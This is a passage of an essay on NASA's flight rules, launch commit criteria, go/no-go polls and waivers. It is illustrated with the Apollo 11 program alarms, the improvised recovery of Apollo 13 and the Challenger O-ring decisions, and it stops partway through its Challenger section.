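# NASA flight rules, launch commit criteria and go/no-go polls, and whether frontier AI launches could use them

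## Mission rules, launch commit criteria and go/no-go polls

Months before a countdown begins, NASA engineers, flight controllers and astronauts agree which conditions forbid a launch and how they will respond to each failure they can foresee. On launch day, the people responsible for each system answer a roll call before each critical step. NASA developed this practice during Project Mercury, the programme that first put Americans in space, and expanded it during Gemini and Apollo. It is best documented for the Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011.

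A NASA *launch commit criterion* is a measurable condition that must hold during the countdown for the launch to proceed, such as an acceptable pressure in a duct or a working radio link. A numerical condition has a *redline*, the limit beyond which a set action follows, such as controllers stopping the clock or a computer shutting down an engine. A *flight rule* is an agreement, made before the flight, on what to do if a given failure occurs in a given phase. Mercury, Gemini and Apollo controllers called it a mission rule. A *go/no-go poll* is a roll call in which the person responsible for each part of the operation says whether that part is ready for the next step.

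Launch commit criteria apply roughly until liftoff, and flight rules apply after it. On the ground, the safe response to most problems is to stay there, so a criterion can simply forbid launch outside a limit. In flight, every response has drawbacks, so the rule writer has to choose the least bad action for that phase and the state of the vehicle. A landing rule from May 1988, which the National Academies reprinted in *Proposed Weather Factors Governing Launch Commit Criteria and Flight Rules*, is a typical example. It set the crosswind limit for a Shuttle landing at 12 knots, because handling became marginal at that point in simulator runs. If one of the units that drive the hydraulics had failed, the limit fell to 10 knots, because losing a second would weaken the steering and brakes.

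Rules for the countdown and rules for the flight were never completely separate. Apollo's book of mission rules covered the countdown too, as Keyser (1974) explained in *Apollo Experience Report*, NASA's own account of the practice. Under the countdown rules, a dead instrument or a fault in the ground equipment could hold the launch, but these rules no longer applied after liftoff. Shuttle controllers applied some landing rules before launch, because a Shuttle that lost an engine during ascent might need a runway within the hour.

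### From Kraft's notebooks to the Apollo rule book

Before NASA existed, aircraft flight-test crews used checklists for particular emergencies. *Mission Designs and Concepts* (von Ehrenfried, 2016) treats these checklists as the precedent that Project Mercury developed into a discipline. Christopher Kraft, NASA's first flight director (the person in charge of the control room during a mission), did most of the early compiling of rules and began filling blue notebooks with them in 1959. He told *Time* that at the first launches "we didn't know how to fly and we didn't know enough rules".

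By the middle of the Gemini programme, with nine crewed missions flown, the notebooks had become a book of 300 pages and 882 entries, with a copy at every console. Time's *Conductor in a Command Post*, a profile of Kraft from those years, describes entries on what to do if the control centre loses voice contact, if cabin pressure fails, or if a hurricane closes in on the landing area. Kraft also put his controllers through weeks of simulations before each launch, with at least a dozen aborts, half a dozen re-entries and half a dozen problems in orbit. Nobody in the room, including Kraft, knew which fault was coming, and nobody could stop a run once it had started. Afterwards he held a debriefing over the intercom that one of his deputies called "a public confessional", where he admitted his own mistakes too.

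During Apollo, the notebooks became a controlled document that managers across NASA had to review. Keyser defined mission rules as agreements among NASA management, the crews, the flight controllers, the programme offices and the contractors who built the hardware. He wanted everything written down as much to settle who had authority to act as for engineering reasons. If that was unclear, a controller might fail to act at all, which he thought could be as disastrous as the wrong action.

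The book contained three kinds of rules. General rules came from the Office of Manned Space Flight at headquarters and covered how to prepare, coordinate and review the other rules. Flight operations rules came from the director of flight operations and the flight director, and set the policy for a mission. Individual controllers then wrote the specific rules, each of which gave the action to take for a particular failure, such as a loss of telemetry from the lunar module during the descent to the Moon.

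Work on mission rules started about two years before the first launch of a new programme. Planners reviewed how onboard and ground systems could fail and drew up constraints on the mission. They preferred to meet a constraint by changing the mission design. Where that did not work and the hazard remained, they wrote a rule so that nobody would violate the constraint in flight. If no rule would do, they changed the mission profile or how the crew ran the system.

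About six months before a launch, NASA assigned the detailed objectives, and controllers began drafting the specific rules from flight-test results, ground tests, engineering simulations and hardware specifications. The crew's procedures were developed at the same time, so each group had to keep up with the other's changes. Objectives and rules also affected each other. A change in the timeline could violate a rule, and an objective could require a new rule if managers wanted it badly enough.

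About 90 days before liftoff, controllers and astronauts began testing the rules in joint simulations. They found wrong rules, missing rules and, often, rules that looked sound on paper but that no one could carry out because the data arrived too late or not at all. The flight director took the revised rules through a review in Houston and then a NASA-wide review, and the teams simulated again. This cycle continued until liftoff, and Keyser considered it the best criticism the rules received.

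The book also marked the points in the mission at which controllers had to commit the spacecraft and crew to the next phase, usually a more dangerous one. For each phase, a chart listed the capabilities the spacecraft needed. Keyser called a "go" a statement of confidence that the vehicle and crew could get through the next phase or come back safely from it. Under this definition, a controller needs grounds for that confidence before saying "go", and knowing of nothing wrong is not enough. After a "no-go", the crew did not enter the next phase, and controllers switched to an alternate mission or ended the flight.

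In flight, the process began when someone noticed an abnormal reading. If the failure was catastrophic and left no time to investigate, the response was to abort immediately. Otherwise, crew and controllers used malfunction procedures, recorded telemetry and data from earlier missions to find the source. They then used the rules, the flight plan and the list of alternate missions to decide how much of the flight they could still carry out.

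Keyser wrote that for about 80 percent of the problems that came up in flight during Apollo, "both large and small", somebody had analysed the problem and documented a response beforehand. He gave no count of problems and no method, so a reader cannot tell how he separated one problem from the next, or whether he gave a sticking switch the same weight as a dead engine. Elsewhere in the report, he described the 80 percent as failures that the rules allowed controllers to handle promptly and accurately, which is a stronger claim than having a documented response. The figure is probably best treated as an insider's estimate, from an organisation describing its own success.

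Controllers solved the other 20 percent of problems, he wrote, with the reasoning they had practised while writing the rules. He thought this was a poorer way to work, because there is little or no time in flight to simulate and review an improvised rule. If he was right, the months of drafting helped even with failures that nobody had listed.

### How the Shuttle programme kept its rules

The Shuttle flew often enough that NASA split its flight rules into two volumes, one with generic rules for all flights and one with rules for a single flight and its payloads. NASA later divided the rules further. For a 2007 mission to the International Space Station, controllers used NASA's *Joint Shuttle-ISS Operational Flight Rules Annex* (2007) alongside separate generic volumes for the Shuttle, the station, the two together and visiting Russian craft.

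According to NASA's *Flight Director Console Handbook* (2006), the engineers responsible for a subsystem drafted its flight rules, and trajectory specialists drafted those on orbital mechanics. Flight surgeons, payload customers and programme managers contributed others. The Flight Director Office ran the reviews. An editor began assembling each flight's annex about eight months before launch, issued a preliminary version a month later, and had a revised version ready for simulations two months before launch. The final version was due one month before launch.

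To change a rule, an engineer filed a change request. Changes to the generic volume needed approval from a flight director, then a board for flight rules, and then the Program Requirements Control Board, which controlled the requirements of the whole programme. Changes during a mission, including new rules proposed by controllers, needed approval only from the flight director and then the *Mission Management Team*, the managers responsible for a Shuttle mission from shortly before launch until after landing.

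### One criterion, field by field

The Shuttle's launch criteria filled a document of their own, NASA's *Launch Commit Criteria and Background*, with one form for each criterion. The form labelled GSE-01 concerns a flow of nitrogen. While ground crews loaded liquid hydrogen and oxygen into the external tank, they blew nitrogen through the orbiter's aft compartment, so that a leak could not build up into an explosive mixture. Two gauges measured the pressure of that flow, one in the supply duct and one at the interface where the duct met the orbiter. The form gives these values, in inches of water:

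| Gauge | Lower redline | Normal reading | Upper redline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply duct | 66 | about 88 | 98 |
| Orbiter interface | 44 | about 69 | 86 |

The top of the form lists the missions it applies to, a revision letter and an authorisation number, which an engineer could use to trace the current limits to the decision behind them. Another field states when the limits apply. GSE-01 applied from the start of tanking, six hours before liftoff on the countdown clock, until the orbiter's own computers took over the sequence 31 seconds before liftoff.

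The reasons take up more of the form than the limits do. Engineers derived the lower redlines from a worst-case leak and a required flow of about 75 pounds of nitrogen a minute, compared with a normal flow of 110. The upper redline at the interface comes from the pressure for which NASA had certified the orbiter's purge ducts, 79 inches of water, plus the pressure lost in the line between the gauge and the orbiter. The upper redline for the supply duct is the reading at which a blockage could leave the compartment with too little nitrogen. Engineers also spaced the limits so that in a real failure the duct reading would go out of range first. If only the interface reading went out of range, the gauge was more likely to be at fault.

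Another field lists the causes of each pattern of readings. When both readings are low, a duct has come apart or the flow control has failed shut. When both are high, something is obstructing the flow or the supply has failed at full pressure. A high reading in the duct with a low one at the interface means the blockage is between the two gauges. The consequences field gives the best argument for the criterion. Without the nitrogen, hazardous gas could accumulate and the hazardous gas detection system's readings would be meaningless, so one fault would remove both the protection and the warning.

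The "preplanned contingency procedure" field is for the response, and NASA left it blank on this form. The form states what forbids the launch and helps an engineer find the fault, but it prescribes no repair, which left only the general procedure for stopping the clock.

### Stopping the clock

A *hold* stops the countdown clock, and a *scrub* ends the attempt for that day. Some holds are planned. NASA's public guide to the Shuttle countdown listed holds of typically four hours at 27 and 19 hours on the clock, to give ground crews time to catch up. Because of planned holds, the clock showed less time than actually remained before launch. When it read three hours, launch was still 5 hours and 50 minutes away, according to the flight director's handbook.

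The section on holds in NASA's *Launch Commit Criteria and Background* directed every spoken request for an unplanned hold to the NASA Test Director, who managed the clock. From nine minutes before liftoff, a computer program called the Ground Launch Sequencer also monitored the measurements and could interrupt the count by itself when one went out of tolerance. Whether a person at a hold switch or the program triggered the hold, the count continued to the next of seven fixed points, each just before an action that changed the state of the vehicle or the pad. These points included seven and a half minutes before liftoff, before the crew's access arm swung back; five minutes, before the orbiter's auxiliary power units started; and just under three minutes, before ground equipment pressurised the oxygen tank.

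The last of the seven points came at 31 seconds. After that a hold was impossible, and the sequencer treated any hold switch as a cutoff, which stopped the launch sequence altogether. This is presumably why GSE-01 expires at the same moment. A bad purge reading before then caused a delay on the pad, but afterward the only remaining response was to abandon the sequence with the orbiter's computers already in charge.

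### The poll

The poll collects what the responsible people know beyond what somebody thought to measure and build into the criteria and sequencers. In a Shuttle countdown it took place during the planned hold at nine minutes, with one poll inside another. The flight director in Houston first asked the controllers in Mission Control, who would run the flight after liftoff, for a go or no-go, then reported a single answer to the test director at Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Houston had already held a round on the launch criteria at two hours and 45 minutes.

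The test director conducted the Florida poll by voice link, according to WordDisk's *Launch status check*. doc.surf's *Launch status check* lists the positions in this order: the test conductors for the orbiter, the tank and boosters, the payload and the launch computers; the Houston flight director; the tracking station; the support test manager; the safety console; the project engineer; the landing and recovery director; the superintendent of the launch range; and the commander in the cockpit. Both pages copy a Wikipedia article, so the exact order is less reliable than the general outline. After the poll, the launch director, the senior official in the firing room, declared whether the mission was go.

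A "no-go" kept the countdown on hold while engineers worked on the problem. If they could not resolve it before the launch window closed, the launch director scrubbed the launch attempt. NASA still polls this way when it buys rocket launches for its satellites and probes. Its directive *Launch Services Program Pre-Launch Readiness Reviews* (2005), renewed in April 2025, requires a "go" from everyone in the final poll.

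These procedures depend on people speaking up with useful information. The flight director's handbook stresses that the "Flight Director has no data" and learns about the spacecraft from what controllers say aloud. NASA therefore trained controllers to report a failure in a fixed pattern: what had broken, which capability was lost and which remained, the flight rule that applied, the options with their pros and cons, and finally a recommendation with the reason for it. The handbook marks the recommendation and its reason as the most critical item. It also says that more people fall short in communication than in any other area.

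The launch director could also use judgement outside the poll. The 1988 weather criteria included a "good sense rule", which let the director hold at any time for unstable weather, even when no limit had been broken. But the director could not launch when a limit had been broken, because NASA did not allow waivers of the Shuttle's weather constraints.

### Reviews, constraints and waivers

Each Shuttle launch went through a series of approvals before the firing room was polled. The programme had four levels of authority. The contractors who built and serviced the hardware were Level IV. Project managers at the NASA centres, each responsible for an element such as the boosters or the orbiter, were Level III. The programme office in Houston, which had to make the elements work together, was Level II, and NASA headquarters was Level I.

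The *Flight Readiness Review* was a series of meetings, from the contractors up to headquarters, in which each level certified to the next that its part was fit to fly. The Mission Operations Directorate, which included the flight controllers, held its own review about a month before launch. The Level I review followed two to three weeks before launch. Two days before launch, the Mission Management Team met to consider whatever had changed since then.

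Beck, Koerner and Knight's (2007) slides for the Mission Operations review before the flight STS-117 rated each area of work green, yellow or red. Green meant ready to support the flight, yellow meant open work that the team expected to finish in time, and red meant either work that the team could not finish without help or a constraint that it could not avoid violating. Teams could bring unfinished work to the review if they disclosed it. One of the flight rules entries was yellow in mid-February, a month before the launch period opened.

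The layers had an obvious weakness, because managers at Level I saw only what the levels below chose to pass up, much as the test director heard one word from Houston. The programme's formal safeguard against losing a problem on the way up was the *launch constraint*. This was an entry in the records that required somebody to resolve an open problem before the next flight or waive the constraint. A *waiver* is a recorded decision by an authorised person to proceed even though a requirement or constraint is not met.

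A programme of this size needs waivers because requirements conflict and some turn out to be stricter than necessary. A signed waiver at least records who approved the exception and why. Repeated waivers are dangerous because each safe flight after one looks like evidence that the requirement never mattered much, which makes the next waiver easier to sign. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later coined the term *normalization of deviance* for the gradual acceptance of results that once counted as departures from what was expected.

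The directive that NASA now applies to the launches it buys forbids waiving a mandatory constraint once the terminal count, the last stretch of the countdown, has begun. Anyone who wants a waiver has to request it earlier, while there is still time to refuse it.

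## Apollo 11 and Apollo 13: a rehearsed failure and an unlisted one

Apollo 11 put the first people on the Moon in July 1969. Two astronauts descended in the lunar module, which had one engine for the descent and another for the return, while the third stayed in lunar orbit in the command module. During the descent, controllers in Houston used telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft radios to the ground, to judge whether the lander could continue. Keyser used the rule on losing that telemetry to show how a mission rule came about.

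### An argument over telemetry

Mission planners found the problem when they worked out a timeline of which way the lander would point. Ground stations would lose its telemetry and tracking between 50,000 and 20,000 feet if the landing site was more than 20 degrees of longitude from the centre of the Moon's near side. That gap covered the first half of powered descent, the long engine burn that began at about 50,000 feet and ended on the surface.

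The lander's contractors proposed changes to the hardware, the software and the crew's procedures, including turning the spacecraft during the gap to point its antenna better at Earth. The spacecraft programme office refused to change hardware or software because of weight, schedule and cost, and neither the crew nor the controllers objected, so only the turn was left. The astronauts did not want a rule that fixed the lander's attitude, especially so long before simulations could show whether it made sense, and they thought voice contact alone was safe enough. The flight controllers studied how losing data would affect crew safety and the mission, and concluded that they had to keep all of the data.

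The controllers put this requirement for constant telemetry into the preliminary rules, while planners looked for attitudes that would hold the link at different landing sites. Everyone then discussed what failures in the lander would mean if the ground could not see them, and the crew agreed to make the turn if necessary. The controllers also compromised, because the joint simulations had given both sides a realistic impression of the descent. Instead of constant telemetry, they required only enough data to make each go/no-go decision on continuing the descent.

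The final rule, number 20-55, gave a separate response for each phase. If the ground lost all telemetry from the lander, these were the responses:

| Phase | Response |
|---|---|
| Docked to the command module | Continue the mission |
| Undocked, before powered descent | Return to the vicinity of the command module; no landing |
| Powered descent, from ignition to "low gate" | Abort and dock as soon as practicable |
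| From low gate to touchdown | Continue the mission |
| On the surface | Lift off at the next launch opportunity |

At low gate, about 500 feet up, the crew took over and flew the lander by hand. The lander could transmit at a high or a low bit rate, and the rule covered the loss of each separately. The less serious loss changed nothing in any phase. The more serious one required an abort if it happened between ignition and low gate, but the crew could stay if it happened on the surface.

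### Why the phase changed the answer

This rule rested on a general guideline for failures during the descent, number 2-25 in NASA's *Apollo 11 Final Flight Mission Rules* (1969). For the first five minutes of powered descent, aborting was preferable to continuing, and the loss of a backup in any critical system was reason enough to abort. After five minutes, landing and then lifting off again was preferable to aborting, and controllers would abort only if the lander was about to lose its ability to land, climb back to a safe orbit or keep the crew alive.

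Eugene Kranz, the flight director for the landing, and Covington gave the reasons in *Flight Control in the Apollo Program*. In the first five minutes, the descent engine had enough propellant to return the lander to orbit by itself, so the crew could keep the descent stage and use its oxygen, water and batteries if the rendezvous took a long time. After five minutes, too little propellant remained to do this. A crew who landed instead could lift off about two hours later, after one orbit of the command module, which left time to study the fault and reconfigure the systems. They would also be making a normal ascent, which they had practised far more than any abort.

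The telemetry rule was an exception to this guideline. After five minutes, the guideline favored landing, but a total loss of telemetry still called for an abort until the lander reached low gate. Under the book's own provision, a specific rule overrode a general one where they differed. The telemetry rule was probably stricter because, after five minutes, controllers had to watch for signs that the lander was losing the ability to land, and they could not do that without telemetry. This mattered less below low gate, because the crew were by then flying by hand and the book listed no trajectory or guidance problem as a cause for abort.

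Houston did lose telemetry on the day. In Spacelog's transcript, Charlie Duke, the astronaut speaking to the crew from Mission Control, reported losing the high bit rate shortly before the lander went behind the Moon. On the next pass he reported losing all data and asked Michael Collins, in the command module, to have the lander reacquire the signal on its high-gain antenna. A few minutes before ignition, Duke recommended that the crew yaw 10 degrees right to strengthen the signal, a small version of the turn the astronauts had once resisted. His next call was "If you read, you're GO for powered descent."

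Under rule 20-55, losing all telemetry at that stage meant no landing. But the rule gave no minimum duration for the loss, so the controllers had to judge whether a link that kept dropping out counted as lost.

### The wrong call on 5 July

Planners wrote in the preface to NASA's *Apollo Flight Mission Rules* (1969), the April edition of the Apollo 11 book, that the rules would undergo an "extensive evaluation" during simulations before the flight. One of the last simulations revealed a gap that remained in the rules after months of drafting.

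On 5 July, 11 days before launch, a simulation supervisor named Richard Koos gave the control team a *program alarm*, a numbered warning from the lander's guidance computer. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)*, the code was 1201, and two astronauts from the Apollo 12 backup crew, Dave Scott and Jim Irwin, were flying the simulated lander. Steve Bales, the guidance controller, could not work out what the code meant and called an abort. Koos told Bales and Kranz afterwards that the abort had been a mistake. The next day he gave the team four more hours of training on program alarms alone.

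Revision B of the rule book, dated two days before the simulation, would not have helped Bales much. Its summary for powered descent had ten entries that called for an abort between ignition and low gate, including missing landing-radar data at 10,000 feet, an engine that had not reached full throttle 26 seconds after the planned ignition, and a crew who could not see the landing site. None was a program alarm. Another, general rule called for two independent indications of a failure, where possible, before the ground requested an abort, so a single code that nobody understood was weak grounds for one.

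Kranz then told Bales and Jack Garman, a computer specialist who supported Bales from a back room, to go through every possible computer error and decide which ones required an abort. According to Monash Lens' *Koos control*, Garman prepared the resulting handwritten sheet of alarms and responses, which was a last-minute addition to the manual. Apollo 11 landed 15 days after the simulation.

### What the computer was doing

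No one had simulated the cause of the alarms in flight. George Cherry, the director of the landing software project, explained it in the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969), a letter to NASA dated two weeks after the landing.

The guidance computer could work on only one job at a time, so a scheduling program called the Executive switched between jobs by priority. Each job held a "core set" of 12 memory registers for its intermediate results until it finished, and a job that handled vectors or matrices also needed a "VAC area" of 43 memory cells. There were five VAC areas. Cherry gave the number of core sets as eight for the revised software that his team was preparing, while the Apollo 11 Lunar Surface Journal, an annotated record of the mission, gives seven. The computer raised alarm 1202 if a new job needed a core set and none was free, and alarm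 1201 if it needed a VAC area and none was free.

The main landing job ran every two seconds. It updated the lander's position and speed, calculated the guidance, and sent commands to the throttle and autopilot. A clock started each run whether or not the previous one had finished. If something slowed the computer down, unfinished runs accumulated, and each kept its memory. Only eight different jobs could run during the landing, and only three of them used a VAC area, so Cherry reasoned that several copies of the same job must have filled the memory.

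When the memory ran out, the computer stopped everything and restarted only the jobs the programmers had marked in advance as essential. This cleared the old runs and any optional display an astronaut had called up. Navigation came first in each run, so the lander's record of its position was unlikely to suffer, though the steering commands could be out of date. A restart could fix a temporary overload, but Cherry considered a permanent one very dangerous. He also pointed out that the programmers might have left a crucial job off their list.

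The extra load came from the rendezvous radar, which the crew needed for finding the command module again and not for landing. Following their checklist, they had set its switch to "auto track". In that position, the radar's angle sensors and the units that digitised their readings worked from electrical signals of the same frequency but with no fixed phase relationship. The two digitising units could then count continuously, at up to 6,400 counts a second each, in an attempt to cancel an error that was not real. Each count took one memory cycle of 11.72 microseconds from the computer:

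2 × 6,400 × 11.72 microseconds ≈ 0.15 seconds lost in every second

The programmers had foreseen that something unknown might take up computing time, so they had tested the landing software against an artificial loss and insisted that it tolerate about 10 percent without an alarm. The radar took about 15 percent, so they had been right to keep a margin for an unknown load but had made it too small.

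The information needed to prevent the alarms existed before the flight. Some engineers understood the connection between the radar and the computer, and many others knew what a 15 percent loss would do to the landing software. Cherry wrote that they "never got together on the subject". He proposed "what if" sessions between hardware and software staff and a review of how accurately the simulators represented the hardware. He also wanted hardware engineers to check the crew's checklist closely, and thought that doing so could have prevented the alarms.

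### From alarm to "go"

The first 1202 alarm came 316 seconds after ignition, with the lander at roughly 34,000 feet. Sixteen seconds earlier, at the five-minute point, the preferred choice under the general guideline had changed from aborting to landing.

Neil Armstrong reported the alarm and then asked Houston for a reading on it. Bales asked Garman, who checked his list and answered that "if it doesn't reoccur too often, we're fine" (collectSPACE, 2016). Bales told Kranz they were go, and Duke passed this to the crew before Kranz had replied. About 27 seconds passed between Armstrong's first report and Duke's "go".

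The second 1202 alarm came 40 seconds after the first. According to Discover's *Apollo 11's "1202 Alarm" Explained*, Buzz Aldrin, beside Armstrong in the lander, noticed a connection with something he was doing. He was requesting a display, which added a small load to a computer that had no capacity left. The log of events in Cherry's letter fits his observation. It shows the request at 304 seconds, 12 seconds before the first alarm, and again at 346 seconds, about 12 seconds before the next.

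Then, with the lander below 5,000 feet, three more alarms, a 1201 and two 1202s, came within 42 seconds. Garman's answer to the first alarm had depended on how often it recurred, but he had not specified how often was too often. Bales and Garman had to decide whether three restarts in less than a minute were too many, and they stayed with "go".

Accounts differ on how much Bales's decision depended on preparation. Science Focus' *Apollo 11 Space Mission* claims that the safety rules were clear and that Bales should have asked Kranz to call off the landing. This is hard to reconcile with Garman's list or the abort summary of 3 July. But the same article quotes Bales, decades later, calling his decision "based more on instinct than hard facts", because nobody knew what was causing the alarms. Both accounts can be partly right, because Garman's list covered what the computer could still do after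 an alarm but could not give the cause, which determined whether the overload would get worse.

Koos had not simulated a radar switch in the wrong position, but the list was still useful because its responses depended on the observable symptom and the remaining capability, not on the cause. Such responses also cover causes that nobody has thought of. Apollo 13 tested this feature of the rules much more severely.

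### Apollo 13: what the rules still settled

On 13 April 1970, Apollo 13 was about 200,000 miles from Earth, on its way to attempt the third Moon landing, when one of its two oxygen tanks failed. The tanks were in the service module, the section behind the command module that also held the main engine. They supplied oxygen for breathing and for three fuel cells, which combined it with hydrogen to make electricity and water. NASA's Apollo 13 Review Board later traced the failure to wires inside the tank that had lost insulation when the tank overheated during ground tests.

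The Apollo 13 crew heard a bang 55 hours and 55 minutes into the flight. Within about three minutes, two of the three fuel cells had stopped working, and the remaining oxygen tank was leaking. Sy Liebergot, the controller responsible for the electrical system, first suspected an instrument problem because so many readings had gone bad at once.

Apollo 13 flew with its own edition of the mission rules. The Apollo 11 edition, nine months older and for the same type of spacecraft, already had rules for several of the decisions that now came up. One rule concerned the *free-return path*, on which the Moon's gravity swings a spacecraft back towards Earth without another large engine burn. Apollo 13 had left that path the day before to reach its landing site.

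| Decision | Apollo 11 rule | What happened on Apollo 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to enter lunar orbit | Only with full redundancy in critical systems; otherwise fly past the Moon | The crew flew past the Moon |
| Whether to stay off the free-return path | Only with supplies and systems fit for a lunar-orbit mission | The crew returned to the free-return path with a burn at about 61 hours 30 minutes |
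| Which engine to use for the trip home | The lander's descent engine, if there is a choice and normal operations are impossible (written for departure from lunar orbit) | The crew used the lander's descent engine |

If the Apollo 13 edition kept these rules, nobody had to debate whether the landing could go ahead. To try to stop the leak, controllers asked the crew to close the valves that fed one of the dead fuel cells. The crew could not reopen these valves in flight, so closing them meant giving up the landing. Fred Haise, the lunar module pilot, asked Houston to confirm he had heard correctly.

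The rules on supplies covered a less severe accident. To enter lunar orbit, NASA required enough reserves for the spacecraft to lose one oxygen tank late in the stay and still come home on an average current of 50 amps. The planners assumed that the other tank would survive, but on Apollo 13 the failure of one tank damaged the plumbing of the other.

The Apollo 11 book did mention the loss of two tanks of the same kind, in the rules for powered descent. That loss and the loss of all three fuel cells were among the few failures in the orbiting spacecraft that required aborting a landing already under way. An abort would have brought the two astronauts back to a command module with no lasting source of power, and the rule did not cover what they should do next.

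### What controllers set aside and what they devised

Kranz had to choose between turning back before the Moon and going around it. Turning back would have been faster, but the crew would have had to drop the lander and fire the main engine, which was in the damaged service module. He chose the slower route around the Moon, which let the crew keep the lander and avoid relying on equipment he could no longer trust.

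About 58 hours and 40 minutes into the flight, the crew moved into the lander and switched off the command module to save its batteries for re-entry. From then on, the flight could not meet the redundancy requirements. The lander was designed to support two people for about two days, and it now had to support three people for nearly four days. Controllers knowingly relaxed some limits to stretch its supplies. For example, they let carbon dioxide rise past the normal level before the crew replaced the first cartridge that absorbed it.

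Other problems had no ready solution. The lander did not have enough of these cartridges, and the command module's spares were square and did not fit the lander's round openings. Engineers in Houston designed an adapter from plastic bags, cardboard, suit hoses and tape, and controllers read the instructions to the crew about a day and a half after the tank failed. The crew could not pick out stars through the debris around the spacecraft, so they checked the guidance system against the Sun. About 79 hours and 28 minutes into the flight, two hours after passing the Moon, they fired the descent engine for more than four minutes. This brought the splashdown forward by about ten hours and moved it from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

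The longest piece of new work was a procedure for starting a cold command module on battery power. Controllers wrote it in three days, though such a procedure normally took them about three months. Ken Mattingly, an astronaut who had lost his place on the flight after exposure to German measles, helped test it in a simulator. The crew splashed down on 17 April, 87 hours after the tank failed.

Some of this had been tried before. In March 1969, the crew of Apollo 9 fired the lander's descent engine with the command module attached. Before Apollo 10, according to Stephen Cass's 2005 account in *IEEE Spectrum*, simulation supervisors simulated a fuel cell failure near the Moon, and the controllers could not get the lander running in time to save the simulated crew. Many at NASA thought the scenario unrealistic, but some of the lander's controllers spent the following months drafting procedures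 for using the lander as a lifeboat, and they had those drafts to start from during Apollo 13.

### Does writing rules prepare people for unlisted failures?

Kranz and Covington counted preparing documents among the programme's most successful training methods, because controllers learned what a rule implied by arguing over the alternatives. They also claimed, as Keyser later did, that controllers could solve problems without a documented response by the same reasoning they used for the rest. Kranz and Covington's article opened with the lightning strikes on Apollo 12 and appeared in March 1970, a month before Apollo 13. They could not have shaped their claim to fit Apollo 13, so that flight was a real test of it.

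The telemetry dispute shows how such preparation could work. To settle it, the crew and the controllers had to spell out which data each decision needed, what could go wrong without that data, and what might replace it. People who have done this for every system know what each phase requires and which other equipment could provide it. Controllers on Apollo 13 needed this knowledge more than any other, because when they lost the service module, they had to find other sources of power, oxygen, water, propulsion and guidance.

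Apollo 11 is weaker evidence for the claim than its fame suggests. The comparison is unusually clean, because the same controller, Bales, faced the same kind of alarm twice within 15 days and made opposite decisions. In between, he and Garman had studied that family of alarms. This is good evidence for simulation and for listing responses, but by 20 July the 1202 alarm was no longer an unlisted failure. The run on 5 July is closer to a test of the claim because Bales, after months of work on the rules, faced an alarm he had no response for, and he made the wrong decision.

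Apollo 13 fits the claim better, but it also fits several other explanations. Controllers had also trained in classes, cockpit trainers, design reviews and long simulations, as Kranz and Covington described, and nobody can separate the effect of writing rules from that of the other training. Engineers and contractors outside the control room did much of the improvised work, and their skill came from building the hardware. The timing was also lucky. If the tank had failed after the landing, the crew would already have used much of the lander's supplies and left its descent stage on the Moon.

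The two flights also differed in how much time people had. Keyser objected to improvised rules because flights rarely leave time to simulate and review them. On Apollo 13, the controllers had more than three days, and they drafted the riskiest procedure, tried it in a simulator and corrected it, as they would have done before a flight. On Apollo 11, the controllers had less than half a minute and relied on a sheet of paper that was at most 15 days old.

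## Challenger: a missing temperature limit and a constraint waived six times

NASA managers heard about a possible fault in the Space Shuttle Challenger on the evening of 27 January 1986, while it was still on the pad. Unlike the controllers in both Apollo cases, whose crews were already in space, they could have waited for warmer weather. They launched the next morning. A joint in the right-hand booster leaked hot gas, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

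No launch commit criterion covered the temperature of Challenger's booster joints, so NASA did not waive a temperature limit, though many people remember the accident that way. Managers did override two other safeguards. The first was a launch constraint on damage to the joints' rubber seals, which a project manager had waived for six flights in a row. The second was advice from engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, not to launch with the seals colder than 53°F. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the officials at the top two levels of management did not know about either, and would probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

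### A seal that had to move

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid propellant. Crews at the launch site connected the cases at *field joints*. Each joint had two rubber O-rings running around the booster, with putty between the rings and the burning propellant. Thiokol's designers expected the pressure at ignition to push the first ring, the primary, into the gap between the metal parts and seal it. The secondary ring was the backup.

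The Rogers Commission traced the problem to a pressure test in 1977. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the gap in the joint, but the metal parts bent away from each other and opened it, so the O-rings had to seal a growing gap. Engineers at Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in Alabama responsible for the boosters, objected several times. In a 1979 memo they called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". In December 1982, Marshall reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that its failure could destroy the vehicle and that it had no dependable backup. NASA normally required a backup for such a part, but Levels I and II waived that requirement in March 1983, which allowed the Shuttle to keep flying.

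Cold made the joint less reliable because it stiffened the rubber O-rings, making them slower to follow the moving metal. In 1985, Thiokol squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then separated the plates at roughly the speed at which the real joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Thiokol told Marshall that August that, in flight, the secondary ring could be relied on to seal only during the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

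### The temperature limit that did exist

James Thomas, the launch director, testified in the Rogers Commission's *Hearings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) that the launch criteria set a temperature limit of 31°F. The Space Review's later article *Weather and launch failures* claims that NASA had no temperature limits for a Shuttle launch.

The testimony shows that Thomas was right. Arnold Aldrich, the Level II programme manager, testified with the weather pages of the criteria, which gave an air temperature range of 31 to 99°F for the whole vehicle. Jesse Moore, who headed Level I, and Charles Stevenson, who led the team that inspected the pad for ice, gave the same range.

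The Space Review is more convincing on where the number came from. It traces 31°F to a general NASA requirements document of 1973, and found little sign that anyone had thought about it when designing the Shuttle. It also puts the air temperature at liftoff in the upper 20s, which would have broken the limit, but the official reading was 36°F. The ice team recorded 24 to 26°F at the pad three hours before launch on the countdown clock, though the launch slipped by two hours to 11:38.

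Challenger was therefore within the written limit, but the limit was a poor guide to the condition of the O-rings. It applied to the air temperature at launch, so a booster could stand in freezing air all night and still meet it once the sun had warmed the pad. A second limit, a minimum of 40°F, applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F that evening. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy Space Center, pointed out that such a large mass of propellant would cool by only a few degrees even after several hours at 100 below zero. The O-rings, which were thin and near the outside of the case, would cool much faster.

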